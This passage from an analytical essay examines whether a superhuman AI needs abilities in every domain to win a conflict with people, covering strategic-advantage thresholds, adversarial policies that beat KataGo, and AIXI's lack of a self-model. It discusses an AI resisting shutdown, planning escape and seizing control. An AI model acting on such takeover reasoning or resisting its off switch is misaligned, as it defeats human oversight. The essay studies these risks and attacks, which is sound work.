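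This is a good argument against a system that reasons its way to every other skill in isolation, but a much weaker one against a system that can also earn money or break into computers, and so get hardware and data. Benthall conceded that the argument was not decisive, and knowing that a limit exists doesn't tell us how far below it a system starts.

A self-improving system might learn too little about people to become superhuman at strategy. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on which abilities make AI dangerous, raises this possibility because a very fast cycle of AI research would have to do almost all its learning about humans without interacting with them in real time, but the essay considers the outcome implausible. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* goes further and argues that no single system will acquire all the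 important skills. It argues that chess misled people because better algorithms and more computing power always improve chess programs, whereas inventing a technology or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge. Knowledge of one field doesn't substitute for knowledge of another, so it predicts many AIs with different strengths, none able to take over.

But different strengths support that conclusion only if an AI can't do without the ones it lacks. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* gives a reason to doubt this: an AI may reach the same result as people by using superhuman ability in another area in place of the skill it lacks. For example, an AI with poor taste in research questions might make up for it by trying far more of them.

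### Yudkowsky's advanced agent properties

Yudkowsky gives a longer and looser list in Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*. He calls an agent "advanced" if it is powerful enough to raise the special safety problems of such machines and to be decisive in large-scale events. He deliberately left the term informal, because several separate properties could make an agent this powerful.

Some of these properties are absolute thresholds, which don't depend on human ability. They include consequentialism, or choosing actions for their expected effects, and big-picture strategic awareness, which includes knowing that one runs on a computer. Other properties are relative to humans, such as strategies that people didn't think of, abilities that grow faster than people can respond, and skills strong enough to overcome a large material disadvantage. Yudkowsky compares the last of these to a superhuman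 Go player who gives a champion a two-stone head start and still wins. In an extreme case, an AI with a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start might defeat the world's combined military forces.

People can raise a relative threshold by improving their own tools, but not an absolute one. A system that understands it has an off-switch will still understand this when its operators have better tools. A commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* suggested continually improving human strategic ability to keep it ahead of AI. The essay's author accepted this in principle but expected AIs to copy many of the improvements, except for changes to people themselves, such as brain implants.

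The most striking item on Yudkowsky's list is an engineering skill. An AI that could predict how proteins fold, design proteins with chosen shapes, and use them to build molecular nanotechnology (tiny machines that assemble things atom by atom) would already have potentially decisive abilities "regardless of its other cognitive performance levels". MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, notes that in protein structure prediction, the first of these steps, AI spent little or no time at the level of top human professionals before overtaking them.

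The argument depends mostly on its last step. A system that could design proteins but do nothing else would still need a laboratory, a plan for using the results, and some reason to want them. If people supplied all three, the danger would come from the people and the system together. For this reason, *Not all capabilities will be created equal* sets the threshold at strategy. The agents to worry about are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action, which includes predicting people, building coalitions and adjusting plans over years. Such an agent doesn't need to be able to solve a Rubik's Cube with its hands, because it can pay someone to do it.

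How much skill is enough remains unsettled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions what level of intelligence a decisive strategic advantage requires, and whether cyberattacks or persuasion alone could secure one.

### Which of these skills need reflection

Yudkowsky's off-switch example requires a modest form of self-knowledge. An AI will resist being switched off if it knows that it has an off switch and that pressing the switch would make its goals harder to achieve, and if it can plan across domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can study the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. An AI planning to escape needs this ability to combine knowledge, in its case about computers, networks and people.

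Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* gives three ways a system can acquire the necessary facts, none of which requires a theory of reasoning. Programmers can teach it the facts, it can discover them if it is a sufficiently general learner, or it can become general enough to discover them if it is good at self-improvement.

Most of Bostrom's superpowers seem to need no more than this. Hacking and business give frequent feedback, so a system can correct many errors without asking what kind of reasoner it is. Technology research requires skill at noticing experimental errors, but not a theory of evidence. Strategizing and manipulation demand more, because the system must allow for opponents who study it. A system that misunderstood how others predict its choices might negotiate badly even if it understood everyone else very well.

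Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares include the ability "to reflect on and improve itself" among the things a superintelligence would do better than humans. It doesn't follow from this description that a system must have this ability in order to win.

Even intelligence amplification, which means improving one's own thinking, may not require reflection. A system could do it by trial and error, changing its code, testing each version and keeping the best. Natural selection produced human intelligence by a process of this kind, without any theory of intelligence.

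Trial and error improves only what the tests measure, though. If the tests cover 19 of 20 domains, each new version may be much stronger in those 19 but no better in the twentieth, or even worse if the changes that help elsewhere do harm there. Amplification can therefore add skills that a system has identified as missing, such as persuasion, without fixing a defect that it cannot score.

### When an advantage is systematic

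A system has systematic cognitive superiority if its advantage over people holds reliably across contests, including ones that people choose. Suppose a system wins 95 per cent of contests against people in 19 domains but only 10 per cent in a twentieth. It loses its advantage if people choose the twentieth domain.

The system wins (19 × 95 + 10) / 20 = 90.75 per cent of the time if the domain is random, 95 per cent if the system picks it, and 10 per cent if people pick it and know where the gap is. The gap therefore lowers its win rate by about four percentage points in a random contest and by 85 in a contest that people choose. If people choose a share h of the contests and the system chooses the rest, it wins 95 − 85h per cent. The system loses most contests only if people choose more than about 53 per cent of them.

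People and an AI can both try to change the domain in which they compete. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter feared that an AI that only traded shares could end up owning much of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would close the stock markets rather than accept this, or make buyers appear in person and sign on paper. People could hardly restrict persuasion or war in the same way, and an AI that recognised a domain where it was weak could avoid competing there.

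People also have to find the gap. Suppose they know that exactly one domain is weak but not which, and they win a contest in a domain chosen at random. The probability that this is the weak domain is only about 49 per cent, because they also win 5 per cent of contests in each of the other 19. A second win in the same domain raises the probability to about 94 per cent, but after two losses there the system may also conclude that the domain is weak.

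The result then depends on how quickly it repairs the gap. Suppose people already know the weak domain and always choose it, and that after a certain number of losses the system repairs the defect completely and wins 95 per cent there too. Its expected share of wins is:

| Number of contests | Repair after 3 losses | Repair after 30 losses | No repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 67% | 10% | 10% |
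| 100 | 92% | 67% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 92% | 10% |

Over a long series of contests, a system that repairs its gaps even slowly regains most of its advantage, but repair makes no difference in a single contest that settles everything, and the side that chooses the domain will probably win. So people gain most from a secret gap if they save it for a moment when one loss is enough to stop the system, because testing the gap repeatedly reveals it.

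The 10 per cent figure also depends on people being able to turn the weakness into wins, which is harder if they can't predict the system's errors. And some gaps, like the Rubik's Cube, are in contests that nobody needs to win.

### Domains with little room above humans

The 95 per cent figure may be too high for many domains, because a system can hardly beat people by much at a task where little improvement on human performance is possible. Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, concentrates on the opposite case, tasks so hard that they have a "low ceiling" even for a mind with unlimited computing power.

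Heninger and Johnson's main evidence is chaos, the property of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations predict well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than historical averages. If errors grow tenfold every three days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only nine days. Quantum effects prevent perfect precision, so no amount of intelligence removes the limit. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

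They don't claim that chaos makes intelligence useless. We can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when we can't predict its exact path. For example, we know that January will be colder than July in London. A manipulator may need only this kind of prediction. An advertiser who can't predict what any one customer will do can still learn which of two advertisements sells more.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* replies that although prediction has limits, this doesn't show that humans are near them. Its main evidence comes from a forecasting tournament on world events, such as whether Greece would leave the EU. The tournament scored forecasters from 0 (perfect) to 2, with random guessing at 0.5. In the first year the best forecasters, most of whom had no special expertise, scored 0.25, and the others scored 0.37. By the end of the second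 year the best had reached 0.07. They predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. If some people can improve this much on others, the ceiling on such questions is probably well above the ordinary human level. However, the questions were mostly about the near future, and the paper accepts that long-term political forecasts may be close to impossible.

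Contests can also reward a small advantage. The same paper quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who describe poker and warfare as very uncertain but say the best moves reliably improve the odds. A player who wins 55 per cent of independent rounds will win a majority of 101 rounds about 84 per cent of the time. Grace also counted competitive tasks among those with plenty of room for improvement, because their value lies in beating the opponent, though she added that the two sides' gains may cancel out if both keep improving.

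But war doesn't consist of 101 independent rounds, and one early defeat can decide the rest. If ten of the 19 strong domains in the example had a low ceiling, so that the system won only 55 per cent of contests there, its average win rate against people who chose a domain at random would fall from 90.75 to 70.75 per cent. People who had not found its blind spot could do much better by choosing any of those ten.

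More ability doesn't always bring more control, either. Grace observed that elephants do not rule gnats. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a related objection to Bostrom from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom inferred that because slightly better brains gave humans so much power, a much better mind would be far more powerful still. Davis replied that a much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. These comparisons weaken any simple rule that the smarter side wins. They count less against the list of superpowers, since elephants are not trying to rule gnats and cannot do technology research.

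### What the winner does afterwards

A system could meet every condition for winning and still have a serious defect that never came up in the conflict. After winning, it would have to make all the decisions, including those that depend on abilities it lacks.

Bostrom's threshold for lasting success allows for this. The "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" is the set of capabilities with which a wise singleton could take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton is an agent that is internally coordinated and has no opponents, and "wise" means patient and knowledgeable about threats to its own survival. Bostrom thought the threshold was low enough that human intelligence would meet it, as would some sets of skills that were strong in only a few narrow areas. But the definition assumes that the singleton is wise, and winning doesn't guarantee that.

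Suppose the winner's decision rule is to accept a 1 per cent chance of destroying everything whenever the prize is large enough. It may never face such a gamble during the conflict. If it takes 100 of them afterwards, its chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The repair process in the earlier example doesn't help, because it depended on losing contests and learning from them, and the winner couldn't learn from a loss that destroyed everything.

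## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple plan

Go programs have been stronger than every human professional for years. In 2022, researchers found a plan that beats the strongest freely available program in most games, and a good amateur can learn to carry it out.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever holds more of the board wins.

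### How KataGo chooses a move

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a look-ahead search. For any position, the network produces a policy, which is a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which is an estimate of the chance of winning. The search then explores possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit. On KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move with the highest

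V + αP√M / (1 + n)

Here V is the average value of the positions examined after that move, P is the move's policy probability, n is the number of positions examined after it, M is the total examined after all moves, and α is a constant. The second term is larger for moves with a high policy probability and few examined positions. Suppose α is 1 and M is 100. A move with V = 0.60, P = 0.5 and n = 80 scores about 0.66, while one with V = 0.55, P = 0.2 and n = 15 scores about 0.68, so the search examines the second move further, even though its average value is lower. At the end, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

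KataGo learned all this by playing against itself. Training pushed its policy towards the moves its search ranked highest, and its value estimates towards the actual results of the games.

Wang and colleagues estimated that the network without search plays like a weak professional. With more than 128 visits per move it is better than any human, and with 512 it is over 600 Elo points above the top player, which implies winning about 97 per cent of games.

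A match in July 2026 suggests that the gap between humans and Go programs may be smaller than many people thought. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. Some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. Lantz's *Go Lives* equates two stones with about one extra move at the start. But Shin doubted that he could win consistently even with two stones, and Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

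### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. In a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, it could also submit any position to KataGo's network and use the output, but it had no access to the network's weights.

A program that trains against itself picks moves as if its opponent will play the way it does. The attacker instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not copy it. An attacker that loses every game learns little, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it improved, they matched it against stronger versions, and then let KataGo search more, up to 131,072 visits per move.

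The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early and then passed as well, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. After KataGo's last move, its estimate of its chance of winning was above 99.5 per cent.

The researchers responded with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until nothing was left to decide, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. But the rule also made the program move in positions where passing is correct because any move loses stones.

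They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's own training had taken. It found a completely different plan, which also worked against the original KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

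More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

The attacker is bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So beginners can beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats champions. Rating scales don't account for such cycles, so KataGo's rating describes only how well it does against opponents who play ordinary Go.

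### The position that KataGo misjudges

The attacker starts by placing a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the attacker started the small group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, and the estimate often collapses only one move before.

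KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested a cause in the LessWrong discussion *Go has been un-solved*. In KataGo's type of network, each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. A natural way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the total from its neighbour on one side and pass the sum to the other side. This works if the group is a line or a branching tree. In a ring, the total can come back round and count the same liberties again, so the network might count 16 liberties for a ring that has eight and treat the ring as safe.

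Wu's evidence was that the misjudgement disappears if someone edits the position to break the ring, even when the small group inside is still surrounded. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that this explanation was broadly right. Large vulnerable rings probably occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so KataGo's games against itself did little to teach it a more complicated way of counting.

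Search isn't an independent check, because it evaluates positions with the same network. It reveals the mistake only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, and the attacker learned to set traps further in advance. In games against KataGo with 1,600 visits per move, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the ring. A more fully trained attacker increased this to 8.4 moves against KataGo with ten million visits.

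### A person can use the same plan

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, learned the plan by studying the attacker's games. In 2023 the Financial Times described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games without further computer help. The opponent, a version of KataGo, was the strongest program available on the server. Pelrine also beat it after giving it a head start of nine stones, which would make a human professional almost certain to win against anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they played at 100,000 visits per move.

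People disputed whether this counts as humans beating the program. One commenter on *Go has been un-solved* objected that a computer had found the plan, using a lot of computing power. The author replied that players have always prepared with books, friends and computers, and that you win by knowing things your opponent doesn't. But the author withdrew the word "un-solved", which suggested that Go had once been solved in the mathematical sense, and proposed a new title like *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

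That title goes too far if "superhuman" means beating people who play ordinary Go, but the games do show that KataGo fails Yudkowsky's efficiency test. Pelrine could predict that KataGo would overestimate its chances whenever it had a certain kind of ring. Humans could exploit this weakness once a machine had found it. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had done so earlier, though people had used KataGo since 2019.

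Keeping a program's workings secret gives only limited protection. Without further training, the attacker built to beat KataGo won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two programs that top humans almost never beat. People have since used the same strategy by hand to beat several other programs, including one with no public code.

### Attempts at repair

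*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's own summary, notes that some people had assumed such weaknesses would disappear once systems became capable enough. Go should be a good setting for removing them, because the rules are fixed, an attacker has few options on each turn, and training already consists of playing against an opponent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and attackers with fresh training beat all of them.

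The first defence, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to start some of its practice games from positions with rings. They did this in 0.08 per cent of games from December 2022, and later in a few tenths of a per cent. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training, each time training KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third was to replace the network with a vision transformer, a design that doesn't rely on passing information from neighbour to neighbour.

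| Defence | Attacks it had already met, or the original attack | Newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice games with rings | Original attacker won 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | Won 47% at 4,096 visits in 2023, and 56% at 65,536 visits in 2024 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | KataGo won over 95% against the previous attacker at 256 visits | One attacker won 81% at 512 visits; another won 42% at 65,536 |
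| Different type of network | Original attacker won 2.5% at 512 visits | Won 78% at 65,536 visits |

The result for the new network counts against part of Wu's explanation. Passing information between neighbours may make the mistake easier to learn, but it can't be the whole cause if a network that works differently has the same weakness. The scarcity of rings in practice games is still a plausible cause of the weakness in both networks.

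Tseng and colleagues also found a blind spot that doesn't involve rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu reported that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule changes. The rule almost never affects the right move, so the network probably learned to ignore it.

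The defences did make attacks take more computing power. One attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo take too much computing power to be practical. But it is difficult to find enough attacks to train on. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Wu also points out that there are an enormous number of possible rings, because they vary in size, in what they enclose and in how many liberties each group has, and that a single attacker probably finds only one or two that work.

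These results cover KataGo only up to its May 2024 network. Newer networks may well resist the attacks in the table, but earlier networks also resisted the attacks they had trained on. Shin's victory in 2026 doesn't settle whether newer networks are still vulnerable, because Shin won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding fights, not by luring KataGo into making a ring. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found a different weakness in programs that learn by playing themselves, mostly at small versions of poker. An opponent that could choose when to remove some of their available moves did much more damage than random removal, and further training didn't help them recover. Unlike the Go attacks, however, this one changes the rules of the game.

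### Having an error and noticing it

KataGo, like AlphaGo, has only one skill, so it is not a superintelligence. But it shows that a system can be far better than people in a domain and still miss an error that people can see. After losing to the same plan 14 times, it would have made the same mistake in the next game, because its network doesn't change during play and it keeps no record of past defeats. Its excellent record in ordinary games doesn't protect it, since an opponent can choose to play for a ring every time.

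If the program's estimates of a 99 per cent chance of winning were accurate, it would lose three games in a row from such positions only about once in a million attempts. So somebody who knew nothing about Go could conclude from the scores alone that the estimates were wrong.

A general system that kept such a record could compare the lost games, see that each had a ring, and test whether the ring mattered by breaking it in a copy of the position, as Wu did. It could then write a short program that counts each liberty once, or practise with rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest a less ambitious version, in which the program updates itself during play while the attacker is still looking for a weakness. They also say that people can easily explain to novices how to defend against rings, so a system that could learn from an explanation might need far fewer examples than KataGo did.

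KataGo could also protect itself without fixing the error, by avoiding rings. Wang and colleagues remark that a person who hates mushrooms is less likely to eat a poisonous one, even if they can't tell which are poisonous. But an opponent who knew that KataGo avoided rings could threaten to force one and gain something each time KataGo backed away.

Still, noticing an error may not be enough to repair it. KataGo's developers knew about the problem, had a good idea of its cause and controlled the whole training process, yet new attacks kept succeeding. A general system that tried to retrain its own network might have the same difficulty.

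One might reply that people also have perceptual illusions that persist even when they know about them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. Measuring the lines doesn't make them look equal. If general intelligence doesn't remove illusions in people, perhaps it wouldn't remove them in machines.

This reply is right about the illusion but wrong about its consequences. Someone who has measured the lines will not bet that one is longer, even if it still looks longer. Pilots flying in cloud can feel that the plane is level when it is turning, so instructors teach them to trust the instruments. A system with a faulty sense of which groups are safe could likewise learn to rely on a separate count whenever its stones form a ring.

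But this works only if the person or system recognises the situation and has time to use the other method. Pilots who know about the illusion sometimes still trust their senses and crash. Rings are easy to recognise, so a general system would have a good chance of dealing with them, but the gift attack uses a shape that is harmless in most games. A system that knew only that it sometimes misjudged positions would not know when to distrust itself.

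## AIXI: the highest possible score and no model of itself

AIXI is a good way to test whether KataGo's blind spot comes from having only one skill. AIXI is a theoretical agent, described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000, that has the highest possible score on a test covering every task a computer could set. Nobody can build it, because no computer could carry out its calculations exactly. But its definition is precise enough for us to work out what it could never learn, including the fact that it was running on a machine.

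### A score for intelligence in general

Hutter and Shane Legg set out the test in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a game or a job. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The parts are:

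- V(π, μ), the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Each environment can pay at most 1 in total.
- K(μ), the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)), the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- E, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. These include games of chance, since a program can specify the odds of a coin toss.

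The test can't weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but then gives 58. An agent that expected 58 would do badly in most simple environments, which would lower its score substantially because those environments have the most weight.

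A toy version shows how the sum works. Suppose there are only three environments, each lasting ten rounds, and the agent presses Left or Right in each round. In the left world, whose program is 2 bits long, every press of Left gives a reward of 0.1. In the right world, whose program is 3 bits long, every press of Right gives 0.1. In the alternating world, whose program is 5 bits long, a press gives 0.1 if it differs from the one before, so the first press gives nothing. The agent doesn't know which world it is in.

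| Agent | Left world (weight 1/4) | Right world (weight 1/8) | Alternating world (weight 1/32) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses Left | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Alternates, starting with Left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Learns | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.388 |

The learning agent presses Left first. If it gets a reward, it must be in the left world, and it keeps pressing Left. If not, it presses Right, which is rewarded in both remaining worlds. The right world is four times as likely as the alternating world (1/8 against 1/32), so it presses Right again. If it gets another reward, it stays with Right, and otherwise it starts to alternate.

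### The agent with the top score

AIXI starts by giving every environment in E a probability equal to its weight. After every observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, works through all the possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

No agent can score higher than AIXI, because the score Υ is the total reward an agent should expect by AIXI's initial beliefs, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise that. Those beliefs give each environment μ the probability 2^(−K(μ)), so the expected total reward of an agent π is Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), which is the formula for Υ. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the score from a ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI.

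The agent with the top score can still do worse than others in some environments. In the toy test, the agent that always alternates beats the learner in the alternating world, because the learner uses a round to find out which world it is in. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AIXI, which earns the most on average but not in every environment.

They nevertheless put AIXI at the top of their continuous scale of machine intelligence, as a limit that ever more powerful systems could approach but never reach. Because AIXI starts out knowing nothing, they say it can fairly be compared with a method of training AI systems but not with a trained system. A more specialised method might beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI would eventually win as the tests became broader.

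### The anvil

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. Similarly, each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. None of these programs produces the actions, so none can represent an event in the world that changes how AIXI chooses.

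This leads to what critics call the anvil problem, in which AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. Bensinger (2014) noted in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its memory chips but would still be confident that damage to the chips could never corrupt its memories.

The problem is narrower than the anvil example suggests, because AIXI can represent something like death. Some of its hypotheses are programs that send a few observations and then nothing more. A comment on Cole Wyeth's essay *responses to all criticisms of aixi* points out that AIXI may sometimes consider such an ending likely. It might therefore avoid anvils because it expects them to end its observations.

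AIXI has more trouble with damage that leaves it running but makes it worse at thinking. Suppose a machine that imitates AIXI earns 9 points a round and has 100 rounds left, and a technician offers it 50 points for permission to remove half its processors. The machine calculates its future score as if its choices will stay as good, so it expects 950 points if it accepts and 900 if it refuses. It accepts, and if its poorer choices then earn only 5 points a round, it ends with 550. A child who has had a fever knows that illness makes it harder to think, but the machine's calculation leaves out any such effect.

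People could exploit this gap without searching for it. Finding KataGo's weakness took a great deal of computing power, but anyone who reads AIXI's definition can see that it would undervalue its own hardware. Because people can predict the direction of this error, AIXI isn't efficient in Yudkowsky's sense.

Rewards are an obvious way for AIXI to learn about the gap from experience, but Bensinger objected that it is too late to punish AIXI once it has smashed itself. Milder warnings would come in time. Wyeth argues that people survived for thousands of years while believing the soul was separate from the body, presumably because pain taught them to protect themselves anyway. If AIXI had sensors that reduced its reward whenever something threatened its hardware, it could learn to avoid such threats long before it knew what the signals meant. This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on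 pain. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know they have bodies. Warning signals also cover only the dangers their designer thought of.

Wyeth also suggests a small change to AIXI that relies less on such signals. AIXI can work out what it would have done at each step and compare this with what its machinery actually did. If engineers tampered harmlessly with its circuits, it would find mismatches and could learn which physical events cause them. It could then infer that a falling anvil would cause a permanent mismatch. Such an agent would protect its hardware without believing that the hardware did its thinking. But it would depend on engineers who already understand the problem to provide the harmless examples it learns from. Wyeth concedes that a direct, naive implementation of AIXI probably could not take control of the world.

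### Worlds that no computer could simulate

AIXI also gives zero probability to any world outside E. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero, so no observation could ever raise that probability.

The philosopher and computer scientist Wei Dai (2005) illustrated this with a story in *is induction unformalizable?* Aliens offer to sell people black boxes that solve the halting problem, meaning that they can tell whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs, so a world containing such a box is not computable. The aliens provide a free sample that answers one question an hour, and scientists find no sign of fraud. Many people want to buy a box, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud has a prior like AIXI's, so it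 concludes that the sample has been right by luck and forbids the purchase.

Even a very sceptical person can change their mind. If they start out thinking there is one chance in a billion that the box is genuine, and that a fake would get each question right half the time, then 40 correct answers, which take less than two days, favour the genuine box by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The odds that it is genuine are then about 1,100 to 1. A more careful person would also consider that the box might be a very good computer.

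In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai argued more broadly that an agent that maximises expected reward using such a prior "would not be able to realize that the prior is wrong". People went from having no concept of probability to inventing this prior, and then came to suspect that it was mistaken or incomplete. Dai found this surprising, because evolution had no obvious reason to make our ancestors good at philosophy. The post doesn't mention uncomputable worlds, but a commenter brought up the halting box and asked whether there was any reason besides intuition to think that people would be right about it and the prior wrong.

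Even if the people were right, AIXI would lose very little. Suppose someone puts a million programs in order and asks the box whether each one stops. Anyone who knows how many of them stop can work out all the answers by running the programs side by side until that many have stopped, since the rest must run forever. That number takes only about 20 bits to write down. The number of wrong predictions that AIXI's method makes is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest description of the data, so AIXI would soon predict the box's answers almost perfectly and would have no reason to put them down to luck. It would think of the box as an extremely good computer and gladly buy one, so the fraud-prevention AI in Dai's story is too pessimistic about its own prior.

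In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, named after the prediction method that AIXI uses, Dai asks whether such an AI might do as well as any other agent we could build, despite having beliefs that we would consider wrong. For the halting box, the answer seems to be nearly yes. AIXI could never repair the gap, but an opponent could hardly profit from it. There is also no evidence that our universe contains anything uncomputable, although Genewein and colleagues note that the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on uncomputable physics.

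Dai considered whether a better prior could remove the gap. The agent could have a prior based on a more powerful kind of computer with a built-in halting box, but it would then give zero probability to boxes that solve the halting problem for that kind of computer. Dai also tried a prior based on descriptions in set theory, the language in which mathematicians can express nearly all of mathematics. That prior gives zero probability to a device that can tell whether any given statement of set theory is true, because set theory can't define its own notion of truth. So every fixed prior of this kind gives zero probability to some device.

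People can't simulate a halting box either, but they can describe one, give the description a small probability, and work out some of its consequences. AIXI can't do this because its hypotheses are programs to run. A machine could do it if its hypotheses were statements to reason about, so it doesn't follow that people have an ability that machines lack.

### A top score by whose standard?

K(μ) depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to write the programs. Legg and Hutter treat this as a minor problem because a program can translate one language into another, so changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to the length of any program. They admit that the change can alter the ranking of agents, but expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent ones.

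But a fixed number of bits can matter a lot. In the toy test, suppose a different language describes the alternating world in 2 bits and the left world in 5. The agent that alternates now scores 0.303 and the one that always presses Left scores 0.031, whereas with the original weights the second agent scored higher.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the problem is worse for agents than for predictors. A predictor eventually sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so a bad reference machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent sees only the results of its own actions. Suppose it can stay in a room for a total reward of 0.2, or open a door that would actually lead to 0.9. Its prior gives an 80 per cent chance that opening the door means no reward ever again. It therefore expects 0.18 from the door, stays in the room,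 and never gets the evidence that would correct its belief.

Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, proved that some choice of reference machine makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy in this way, as long as AIXI can still expect some reward from following it. They concluded that the Legg–Hutter score is entirely subjective. AIXI still has the top score on any given reference machine, but on a bad one it might sit in a room forever.

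*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simple ones more weight. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest training systems on as much data as possible from the sources we care about.

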